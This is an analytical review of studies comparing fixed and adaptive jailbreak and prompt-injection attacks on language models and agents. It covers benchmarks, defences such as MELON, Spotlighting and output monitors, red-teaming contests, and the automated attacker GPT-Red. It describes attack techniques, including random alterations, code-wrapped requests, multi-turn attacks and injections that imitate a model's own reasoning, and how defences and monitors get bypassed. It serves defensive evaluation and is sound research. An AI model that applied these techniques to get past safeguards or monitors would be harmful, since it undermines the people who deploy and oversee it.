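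*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) had already reported this kind of growth for an attack that resends a request with random alterations. Its success rate (ASR) after $N$ attempts roughly followed $-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points to the same pattern in models' repeated attempts at mathematical problems. If all goals were equally hard, the share not yet achieved would shrink exponentially. The slower decline suggests that some goals are much harder than others.

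Even an unchanged request can eventually succeed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating requests word for word gave an apparent success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a language model judged the answers and 42% in the researchers' informal reading. The paper does not establish how many of the extra successes are real rather than mistakes by the judge. Jordan rarely saw repetition change the answer, but tried each request only four times.

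### A benchmark with 15 rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested models in 21 scenarios, most of them prompt injections or attempts to extract private data. In each scenario, the target model does a task such as reviewing code or extracting action items from a meeting, while an attacker model controls part of what the target reads. A program checks the output for a specific failure, such as revealing a protected password or accepting a paper whose scores were too low.

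Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as attacker and as target. Every pairing played every scenario five times, giving 945 battles of up to 15 rounds each. The attacker kept its earlier messages, the replies and the scorer's feedback from round to round, while the target started a new session each round. The table shows the share of battles the attacker won within a given number of rounds.

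| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

Jain and colleagues' abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives slightly higher 15-round rates of 8.3% to 19.0%, which imply 121 successes instead of 108. The full paper mentions 13 battles that ended early on events its final scoring does not count, which would explain the difference.

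The rise from 0.3% to 11.4% is not all due to adaptation, and adaptation's share is uncertain because the 0.3% comes from only three successes. If the average success rate is 0.3%, fifteen independent attempts could achieve at most 4.7%, which would leave a clear gain from adaptation. But the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9%, and repetition alone could then reach 13%.

The timing of the successes is better evidence. If an attacker only repeats, the success rate among the battles still running cannot rise from one round to the next, because the easy battles end first. In the benchmark, it rose from 0.3% in the first round to about 1.7% per round in the next two, then settled between 0.5% and 0.8%. If the battles were independent and the chance of success had stayed constant over the first three rounds, the probability of so few of the 35 successes falling in the first round would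 be less than 1 in 1,000.

The attackers may also have used the first round to probe the target. Jain and colleagues calculated the rates for shorter budgets by cutting off the 15-round battles early, so an attacker told it had only one attempt might have opened more aggressively and done better than 0.3%.

### Two controlled comparisons

Jain and colleagues ran a non-adaptive control on three of the scenarios. An attacker with access to its history won 13 of 36 battles, while an attacker without it won none of 36. Both had 15 attempts per battle. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the target approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but leaving them out changes the result little.

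The control measures the value of memory as a whole and doesn't isolate the value of reading the replies. The attacker without history also couldn't see its own earlier messages, so it may have written much the same thing 15 times. A third attacker that could see its old messages but none of the replies or scores would show how much of the gain came from avoiding repetition. The gain also depended on the attacker model. With history, Opus won 11 of its 18 battles and GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18.

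*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google study of detectors that use a model's internal activity to catch misuse, found no advantage in adapting over repeating in one experiment. An attacker model had up to 10 turns to get a request about cyberattacks past a monitor and obtain a harmful answer. It received feedback on which of its earlier attempts had passed the monitor and which had succeeded. The researchers ran it 20 times on each of 100 requests and counted, for each request, the number of runs $M$ that succeeded on the first turn. They then estimated the chance that at least one of $T$ independent first turns would succeed as $1-(1-M/20)^T$.

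Repeating the first turn succeeded more often than adapting at every number of turns above one. This remained true after the researchers improved the attacker's instructions, which raised its single-turn success rate from 20% to 26%. When they also gave the attacker a few successful and failed attempts from other runs, adapting did better than repeating, but by a negligible margin.

The estimate for repetition is, if anything, too low. A request with a true success rate of 5% has a 36% chance of producing no successes in 20 runs, and the formula then gives a zero chance of success for any number of repeats. Adapting did worse than repetition even though this error, averaged over many requests, favours adapting.

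The two experiments may disagree because their single-attempt success rates differ. If every request had a 20% chance per attempt, ten repeats would achieve 89% of the goals, so feedback could add little. Revising a message may also work less well than starting fresh, because the revision may stay too close to the message that failed. In Jain and colleagues' scenarios, a fresh attempt almost never worked, so repeating gained little. This explanation is untested, and the experiments also used different models and kinds of attack. Google's researchers could check it by sorting their 100 requests by first-turn success rate and seeing whether adapting helped on the hardest ones.

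Repeated attempts without adaptation can succeed so often that a test can't detect any gain from adapting. In *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (2026), a control that picked strategies at random, without feedback, achieved all 33 goals against GPT-4o in classical Chinese, with up to 25 attempts per goal. The researchers had finished only this one of six planned comparisons, and they call the result preliminary.

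### Equal numbers of messages

Most studies compare whole attack methods rather than testing the same method with and without feedback. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) allowed each of 11 methods up to 100 messages to the target per goal. On the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, TAP, a tree search guided by feedback, had a 60.5% success rate after five messages, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, which makes random alterations. After 100 messages, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

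Which method did better after 100 messages also depended on the target. TAP led by 85.0% to 54.5% on GPT-4o, but Best-of-N was well ahead on both of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of adaptation, because TAP rewrites the request as readable text while Best-of-N scrambles it. A fixed set of eight templates that hide the request in computer code averaged 90.7% over the five targets, above both Best-of-N (81.3%) and TAP (70.3%). A single automated judge scored all of these results, and its mistakes would favour methods that made more attempts.

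Counting only messages to the target can also miss some of the attacker's work. ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate, 98.7%, and needed only 3.9 messages per goal. But it rewrites and checks its drafts with its own models before sending anything, so a limit on the attacker's computation would affect it more than a limit on messages.

Jain and colleagues also report that their three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, but this took three times as many battles. No two attackers found the same input, so these totals simply count successes. With that many battles, the best attacker would have found three times as many inputs if its success rate had stayed the same. The pooled attackers did find some weaknesses that the Opus attacker had missed, in three scenarios against Gemini and one against GPT-5.4.

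### Within a conversation, across conversations, or to a defence

When an attacker adapts within one conversation, the earlier messages from both sides stay in the target's context. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) split five multi-turn attacks into interchangeable parts and compared them with equal limits on turns and retries. In some methods, all the messages are planned in advance, while in others each message is written in response to the target's last reply. The part that writes the messages accounted for most of the difference in success. Rewriting refused messages and deciding when to retry or start over gave moderate gains.

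These results don't measure the gain from adapting alone, because the methods also differ in the quality of the messages they produce. Even the methods that plan ahead revise a message after a refusal. Zhang and colleagues also found that repeated random sampling from one fixed strategy could rival methods that devise many strategies, if the component that wrote the messages was good.

When an attacker adapts across fresh conversations, it remembers its failures but the target doesn't. Jain and colleagues tested how much this helps the attacker by giving the target a memory in three scenarios and leaving the attacker's instructions unchanged. The attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. Most of the drop came from the meeting-notes scenario, where successes fell from 13 of 18 battles to 1 of 18. In the other two scenarios combined, they fell only from 18 of 36 to 16 of 36. So a target's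 memory may protect it well in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

Jain and colleagues also saved 62 successful message sequences and replayed them unchanged. The sequences succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the original target but only 11.8% against the other two models. This suggests that the attackers had found weaknesses specific to their targets, but part of the drop reflects how hard the other models were to attack. Of the 62 sequences, 38 came from attacks on Gemini, the easiest target, and sequences that had worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials.

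Nasr and colleagues also tested what an attacker gains by knowing the defence in advance. Their search program succeeded against the MELON defence 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with it. This information can raise both $p_i$, the chance of success on the first attempt, and the later $q_{i,t}$. If a tester gives it to both the repeating and the adaptive attacker, the difference in their success rates measures only the gain from feedback during the attack. To measure the value of the information, the tester has to run the same attacker with and without it.

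## How far do fixed lists understate an adaptive attacker?

In the best-known studies, models that resist nearly every attack on a fixed list fail against most attacks written specifically for them. But none of these studies ran the same attacker without feedback, so the gap also includes the effects of extra attempts, better attack texts and sometimes different people or tasks.

### Twelve published defences

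Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, choosing for each the attack they thought most likely to break it. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

For eight of the defences, the test was AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant that can use email, calendars and files works on a user's task while reading material that contains a prompt injection. The fixed attack was a single template that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive attack was Nasr and colleagues' search program, with up to 800 queries for each of 80 test cases. These are some of the 32 combinations of model and defence:

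| Model and defence | Fixed template | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| The same model after MetaSecAlign training | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
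| GPT-5 mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

MetaSecAlign trains the model on examples of injections. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it. MELON reruns the assistant with a neutral request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same action. PIGuard is a trained detector. The medians exclude cases where the search never succeeded.

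The two Llama rows are the fairest comparison because they share the same base model, test cases and attacker. Training cut the template's success rate from 35% to 5% but barely changed the search's success rate, though the search needed more queries. A designer who ran only the template would have concluded that the training removed most of the risk.

Testing with the template correctly showed that Spotlighting gave Gemini little protection, since the defence lowered the template's success rate by only two points. Nasr and colleagues mention fixed-attack success rates as low as 1% for defences that only change the prompt. But that 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to a model already trained with MetaSecAlign, so most of the resistance came from the training.

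The 90% headline also depends on the model. The search reached at least 90% in 14 of the 28 pairings of seven defences with four models. Over all 28, the template averaged 11% and the search 83%. Against GPT-5 mini, the search never exceeded 81%, and Spotlighting reduced its success rate from 75% to 47%. That drop conflicts with the paper's statement that prompt-based defences add no robustness. With 80 cases, it is unlikely to be sampling error, although each rate comes from one run of a search whose results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect that several parallel runs would also achieve a high rate against GPT-5 mini.

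It is unclear how much of the gap is due to feedback, since the template was one text and the search could try hundreds. On Gemini and Llama without a defence, half of the successful searches needed no more than 13 or 14 queries. If the program tests eight new messages in each round, as its description seems to say, those searches ended by the second round, before the attacker could have learned much. So a large part of the gap on these models probably comes from better texts. Feedback may have helped more in the longer searches against GPT-5 mini, but those also gave the attacker more tries.

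The other four defences have no comparison of this kind. On HarmBench, a trained attacker model succeeded on 98% of goals against RPO, which optimises the instructions in the model's prompt, and on 100% against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model. The earlier low rates come from the designers' own papers. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure, which limits the other differences between the tests but doesn't remove them.

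### Large budgets and the choice of defences

A defender could reply that almost any defence can be broken with enough effort. Nasr and colleagues openly gave their attackers large budgets to test whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence offers no real security if it can be broken with a day's work on rented hardware. That standard is reasonable for a company facing determined attackers, but the rates they measured don't predict how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

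They also warn against using the rates to compare defences, since the benchmarks and attacks differ. PIGuard, for example, looks strongest in the table but cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. A detector that blocks that much legitimate work would probably have to be less strict in a real product.

Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan all of an assistant's actions before it reads any untrusted material, because the attack would almost always fail in the study's scenarios. Such systems suit only a limited range of tasks. Because the study omitted them, it supports a claim about twelve defences of four common types, not about every possible defence.

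Another research team found smaller gaps against some of the same defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports that, on the small model Qwen3-4B, the most successful attack on each existing defence had an average success rate of 21.7% with fixed templates and 41.8% with adaptive attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points. These gaps are probably too large, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases from a vulnerable subset. In these tests, attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign succeeded at most 50% of the time. The search by Nasr and colleagues reached 71%, 95% and 96% against the same three, so the measured gap depends heavily on the strength of the attacker.

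A few newer defences have low attack success rates under both kinds of test. *AttriGuard* (2026) presents a defence that tries to work out what caused each of an assistant's actions. With 200 queries per case, its designers' adaptive attack succeeded in 6.56% of cases on Gemini and 9.84% on Llama. Raising the limit to 500 queries on Gemini helped the attacker against older defences but not against AttriGuard. This is the right kind of test, but the Gemini figure is only 4 successes in 61 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 16%. The designers also used a stricter safety setting for the adaptive test and chose the attack themselves.

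### Five hundred contestants

Nasr and colleagues also held a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote prompt injections for AgentDojo tasks, watched the assistant's reasoning and actions as it ran, and revised their injections. They did not know which systems had a defence. The shortest successful injection earned the highest score, which encouraged contestants to keep experimenting after they first succeeded.

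The contest and the search program had 29 scenarios in common. The program succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. The contestants succeeded in all 29, but a scenario counted as broken if any one person broke it. If 300 people each had an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or 95%. The program had only one run per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues think that restarts would have helped it considerably.

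Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two people did worse than the program. The group result is therefore relevant to a company that expects hundreds of attackers, while the individual results are closer to what one skilled attacker could do.

Only 0.0% of the contest's submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON succeeded, after rounding, although somebody eventually beat every challenge. Per-submission rates are also a poor measure of the defences. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard, a detector that can block an attack but has no obvious way to help one. The higher rate more likely reflects differences in who took part and how hard they tried.

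### OpenAI's paid attackers

There is no matching list of human-written attacks to compare with the contestants' results. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a comparison in *IH-Challenge*, because they tested the same OpenAI models on both fixed and adaptive human attacks. They trained GPT-5 mini to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions in case they conflict. The system's operator comes first, then the application's developer, then the user, and finally any text the model reads through its tools.

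In a typical task, the operator tells the model to keep a number secret or to answer only in a certain format, and the attacker tries to make it break the rule. A short program checks the reply, so scoring errors are unlikely. Breaking these rules does no harm in itself, so the success rates may not carry over to requests for dangerous information.

OpenAI paid 127 people to attack three systems: the original model, the trained model, and the trained model with an output monitor, which is a second copy of the model that reviews each answer. Each person received ten assignments, each pairing one system with one of 19 types of task. Every pairing had a bounty, usually $510, that the successful attackers shared, so they earned more from tasks that few others could solve and had a reason to keep their methods secret.

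| System | Assignments | Average attempts | Success by assignment | Success by attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The training clearly helped, since people succeeded less often despite making more attempts. The exact success rates are less certain, because 127 people with ten assignments each would make 1,270 assignments, but the results cover only 804. If the missing assignments include ones that people abandoned when they were going badly, the reported rates are too high.

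The rates also count each attacker separately, unlike the group result in the contest. Each system had about 14 assignments for each type of task. If every attacker had the same independent 11.7% chance of success, at least one of 14 would succeed 82% of the time. This is an upper bound, but it shows how much pooling attackers could by itself raise the success rate.

For the matching fixed test, Guo and colleagues used attacks from an earlier human red-teaming campaign on the same kinds of task. They chart the results and describe the improvement after training as significant. The closest results in their tables come from conversations in which human red-teamers had attacked earlier OpenAI models. When the user's instructions conflicted with the operator's, GPT-5 mini failed in 16% of these conversations before training and 5% afterwards. The paid attackers succeeded 36.2% of the time before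 training and 11.7% afterwards, about 2.3 times the failure rate in the conversations in both cases. The similarity of the two ratios may be a coincidence, because the tasks were different and a language model judged many of the replies.

Per attempt, however, paid attackers succeeded far less often than the conversations on the list, with an average success rate of 1.5% against the original model. Lists like this tend to keep attacks that worked on some earlier model, while the 1.5% includes every failed idea the attackers tried.

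A fixed list can even produce a higher failure rate than adaptive attackers do over a whole assignment. GPT-5 mini failed 56% of the time on OpenAI's internal list of machine-generated prompt injections, while paid attackers succeeded against it in 36.2% of assignments. After training, the model resisted every attack on the list, but people still succeeded in 11.7% of assignments. The tasks were again different, but a list of strong attacks can be harder on an unprepared model than a few dozen attempts by an average person.

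### When a defence does better under adaptive attack

The output monitor looked more useful in adaptive tests than in fixed ones. On the fixed tests, Guo and colleagues found that adding safeguards like this to the trained model gained little robustness and lost more general ability. With adaptive human attackers, the monitor was associated with a drop in the success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%.

The researchers also trained an attacker model against a frozen copy of the trained model. The attacker's success rate started low and rose as it learned, though more slowly with the monitor in place. This is good evidence that feedback helps an attacker, because the model under attack, the types of task and the checking programs stayed the same throughout. But the attacker learned over many training steps, so the result doesn't show how much a person gains from reading a refusal and trying again.

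The monitor may have helped little on the fixed tests because the trained model already passed about 94% of OpenAI's robustness tests on average, which left few failures to catch. An adaptive attacker searches for the remaining failures and has to find a text that gets past both the model and the monitor.

The human result is weaker evidence than it looks. It rests on 31 successes without the monitor and 19 with it, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time even if all the assignments were independent. Every flagged reply also counted as a failed attack, so a monitor that flagged too many harmless replies would still have scored well.

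### Government tests of agent hijacking

The third comparison comes from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It reports prompt injection tests on AgentDojo against an assistant that used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. This version resisted the benchmark's own attacks much better than the previous version did, and the strongest of those attacks succeeded only 11% of the time.

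CAISI then organised a red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute. The team wrote new attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in a simulated office, and tested them on tasks it had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's other three settings, where the assistant handled travel, banking and Slack messages.

The red-teamers adapted the new attack to the model before the final test and didn't revise it in response to the held-back tasks, so by then it was also a fixed text. AgentDojo normally allows an attack only one attempt, so neither extra attempts nor feedback during the test explains the 70-point gap. Nearly all of the gap must come from replacing old texts with new ones written for this model. Selection may explain a little of it, since the 81% is for the best of several new attacks, but the 11%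 is also the best of several.

CAISI's comparison is therefore the cleanest of the four, but it provides the least evidence about adaptation during an attack. A tester given the new texts as a list would have found the same weakness without adapting anything.

CAISI measured the effect of repetition separately, using five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. Some cases must have been much harder than others, because if every try had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 tries would almost never all fail. The 23-point gain can't be added to the 70 points from the new texts, because the two tests used different sets of goals.

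A later public contest had more than 400 participants, who made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful attack against every model, but sharp differences in how many succeeded. Each model faced over 19,000 attempts on average, so a single success is weak evidence of how vulnerable a model is, and the number of successes is more informative.

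### Scale AI's human red-teamers

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, argued against relying on automated tests before most of this work appeared. They had experienced red-teamers from Scale AI attack four defences for the small model Llama-3-8B, using 240 attack goals from HarmBench. The red-teamers could hold conversations of any length. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated single-turn attacks.

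| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (earlier study) | 0% (earlier study) | 70.4% |

Li and colleagues summarise the human attackers' success rate as more than 70% against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated attack. Their measurements fit that summary well for LAT, but humans reached only 51.7% against RR, and DERTA was already weak against the automated attacks. CYGNET's automated results come from its designers, who may have used a different system prompt, so Li and colleagues advise against comparing those results directly with the human result.

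The automated attacks were not a fixed list either, since PAIR, the most successful of them against RR and LAT, is adaptive. Two others used the model's internal workings, which the human attackers couldn't see. The study therefore compares multi-turn human attacks with single-turn automated ones.

The number of turns probably accounts for part of the gap, since 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench used more than one turn. Time is another difference, as each red-teamer had up to 30 minutes per goal, and up to three could work on it one after another, each starting from scratch. The programs ran with their default settings. Li and colleagues point out that people cost far more, so a comparison at equal cost might come out differently.

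The judging did not favour the human attackers, so it is unlikely to explain gaps of 40 to 65 points on RR and LAT. A human attack counted as successful only if a reviewer and then GPT-4o accepted it, and GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the attacks that reviewers had accepted. For the automated attacks, GPT-4o selected possible successes and a person checked them. A person also checked a sample of 100 replies that GPT-4o had labelled harmless and found no missed successes.

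### No single multiplier

The four comparisons use different baselines and allow different things to change along with adaptation.

| Study | Fixed or weaker test | Adaptive or tailored test | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | One template: 11% on average over 28 pairings | Search: 83% on average | Up to 800 queries instead of one text |
| Guo and colleagues | Conversations from earlier red-teaming: 16% before training, 5% after | Paid attackers: 36.2% before, 11.7% after | Tasks, judges and dozens of attempts instead of one |
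| CAISI | Best existing attack: 11% | Best new attack: 81% | Little besides the texts, which the red team wrote for this model |
| Li and colleagues | Six automated attacks combined: 8.3% to 68.3% on three defences | Human red-teamers: 51.7% to 87.9% | People instead of programs, many turns instead of one, time and cost |

The gap between fixed-list and adaptive results varies too much across these tests for a single multiplier to estimate the real risk. CAISI's figures give a factor of 7.4. Li and colleagues' results give 7.5 for LAT but 1.3 for DERTA. In Franco's tests of Anthropic's models, a tree search succeeded about 50 times as often per attempt as fixed disguises on Opus 4.8, and more than 100 times as often on Fable 5.

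Much of this variation is arithmetic. If $f$ is the success rate on the fixed list and $a$ the rate for the adaptive attacker, then $a$ can't exceed 1, so

$$\frac{a}{f} \le \frac{1}{f}$$

If a fixed list succeeds 35% of the time, an adaptive attacker's success rate can be at most about 2.9 times as high. If the list succeeds 1% of the time, that factor can reach 100, so a large factor may mean only that the list was weak. If the list never succeeds, the factor is undefined. In 12 of the 32 combinations that Nasr and colleagues tested, the template never succeeded, while the search succeeded between 47% and 89% of the time.

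Adding a fixed number of points to the fixed-list score works no better, because the gap also depends on who is attacking. Two of the studies cover the same defense, since RR is the method behind Circuit Breakers. On HarmBench, six automated attacks together succeeded on 8.3% of goals, human red-teamers on 51.7%, and Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker on 100%. The two studies may have used different goals and different versions of the defended model, but one fixed-list score for the method could not have predicted both higher figures.

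Adaptive testing also sometimes reverses the ranking of two defences, which multiplying the fixed-list results by a constant would not do. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two training methods, ACT and BCT, on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. BCT did better on the fixed tests. But when an attacker model was trained separately for each target, attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT.

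## Do human attackers still find what automated ones miss?

People did better than programs in two of the studies above. Scale AI's red-teamers got past defences that stopped most automated attacks, and Nasr and colleagues' contestants together broke all 29 shared scenarios, while the search program broke 69%. In July 2026, however, OpenAI reported that an attacker model called GPT-Red did better than people. This is good evidence that a trained program now beats a typical human attempt at a set task, but much weaker evidence that people have nothing left to find, because the human figure doesn't measure what a group of people can achieve.

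### The arguments for people and for programs

The main argument for human attackers is that they can invent new attacks. Someone who notices an odd phrase in a refusal can try an approach that nobody has listed, while a program may be limited to the kinds of attack that its designers or training supplied. In a post on new methods for automated red-teaming, OpenAI acknowledged that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

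Automated attackers don't get bored, and they can work on thousands of goals at once. They may also improve quickly, since OpenAI expects attackers built on its frontier models to get better whenever those models do. But the targets improve too, so a stronger attacker won't necessarily succeed more often.

Trained attackers can also handle goals they weren't trained on. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on one set of attack goals and tested it on another. It succeeded more often than the same model without the training. However, a second language model suggested ways to disguise the requests in both sets, so the experiment doesn't show whether the attacker could invent a new kind of attack.

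### Two public contests

Much of the large-scale data on human attackers comes from two contests on Gray Swan's platform. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which ran for a month in spring 2025. Contestants could attack an agent directly in conversation or plant a prompt injection in material it read.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second contest, which took place in late 2025 and allowed only planted injections. It appears to be the contest with 13 models that CAISI wrote about. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply.

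| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Zou and colleagues also report a much higher average success rate, 12.7%, when they count per user session instead of per attempt. By that measure, planted injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%, although the two kinds of attack had different scenarios.

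Contestants broke every model in both contests, but they broke some much more often than others. In the second contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and Gemini in all 37. The models appeared under false names, and most of them drew between 130 and 160 attackers each, so popularity is unlikely to explain the gap.

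Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. Text that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded most often, at 4.3%. Promises and threats succeeded 4.0% of the time, false social proof 3.5%, impersonating someone with authority 3.4%, and urgency 3.3%. Emotional appeals succeeded least often, at 1.6%. Most of the social strategies were close to the overall average of 3.2%. The average attempt combined four strategies, so these figures don't measure the effect of any single strategy.

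### How well human attacks carry over

After the second contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on the most robust models transferred best. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues saw the same pattern in their contest, and a talk about it, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives a transfer rate of 15% to 50%, depending on the model.

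Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The contestants who beat Opus may also have been better attackers, whose texts would have worked on many models whichever one they targeted. Randomly assigning contestants to models would help distinguish between the two explanations.

The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person wrote all 63 texts in the largest family of near-identical attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An average over all contestants is therefore a poor measure of what the most inventive ones can do.

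Contests are also cheaper than advocates of automation usually imply. Prize money came to about $2.80 per successful attack in the first contest and $4.60 in the second, before staff and computing costs. Contestants put in many hours for little or no pay. Once an automated attacker is trained, each extra attempt costs little, but OpenAI used roughly as much computation to train GPT-Red as it uses for the equivalent stage of training a production model.

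### GPT-Red and the contestants

GPT-Red can send a draft attack to the target, see what happens and revise the draft before submitting it. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested it on the scenarios of the late-2025 contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target, and report in *GPT-Red* that it substantially outperformed human red-teamers. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

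GPT-5.1 was one of the models in the contest, and the announcement describes people and GPT-Red as independently proposing attacks against it. So OpenAI didn't replay people's old attacks against a newer model, which would have been unfair to them.

But the 13% can't be the share of scenarios in which contestants broke GPT-5.1, unless OpenAI's copy of the contest counted successes differently. For their reruns, Dziemian and colleagues kept at most nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario, and 109 of these had beaten GPT-5.1. Twelve scenarios could supply at most 108, so contestants must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. The share of scenarios it faced must be more than 32%, because it joined only for the second main round and so faced fewer than 41. It also received the fewest attempts of any model.

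The 13% is more likely an average over individual human attacks. Wallace and colleagues report average success rates, and they say they removed the human-written attack from each environment and had the models write a new one. If the human figure includes attacks written for other models in the contest, it partly measures how well a fixed list works. Even if every attack was aimed at GPT-5.1, the study compares a single human text with the last of many drafts by GPT-Red.

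That difference could account for a lot. If each human attempt had an independent 13% chance of success in every scenario, 13 attempts per scenario would succeed in

$$1 - (1-0.13)^{13} = 84\%$$

of them, which is GPT-Red's result. The real figure for 13 attempts would be lower, because some scenarios are harder than others. Wallace and colleagues' own baseline also suggests that drafting matters. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human figure with a single attack and did significantly better when it could test drafts on the target.

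The gain from drafting doesn't come only from extra attempts. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker model the same number of queries either as independent attempts or one after another with feedback. Feedback produced a higher success rate, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. This third controlled comparison, alongside those by Jain and colleagues and by Google, favours adapting.

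GPT-Red also had two advantages over the contestants. Its tool for testing drafts can return the probabilities that the target assigned to its words, along with feedback from judge models. And although the scenarios were new to GPT-Red, OpenAI had trained it against models like the target, using a range of the company's earlier models up to GPT-5.5. The contestants faced models under false names.

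Wallace and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

 

Wallace and colleagues reran the contestants' old attacks on the later GPT-5.6, and none of them worked. GPT-Red's new attacks on the model still succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the low rate partly measures how well a model resists an attacker it was trained against. New human attacks on GPT-5.6 would be a much better test of what GPT-Red misses.

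### Who found the new attack first?

OpenAI's main example of invention is an attack that imitates the target model's reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's text as its own earlier thoughts. In its announcement, OpenAI calls this a novel class of attack, found by an early version of GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues call it independently novel at the time of discovery and mention other researchers who found it at about the same time.

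People were already using fake reasoning in spring 2025. Zou and colleagues list it among the common strategies in their contest, with a successful example against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By the end of that year, it was the most successful of the 27 strategies in the second contest. GPT-Red's versions may be more elaborate, and it may have developed the technique independently. But it started from GPT-5.5, which could have learned about the technique from published accounts.

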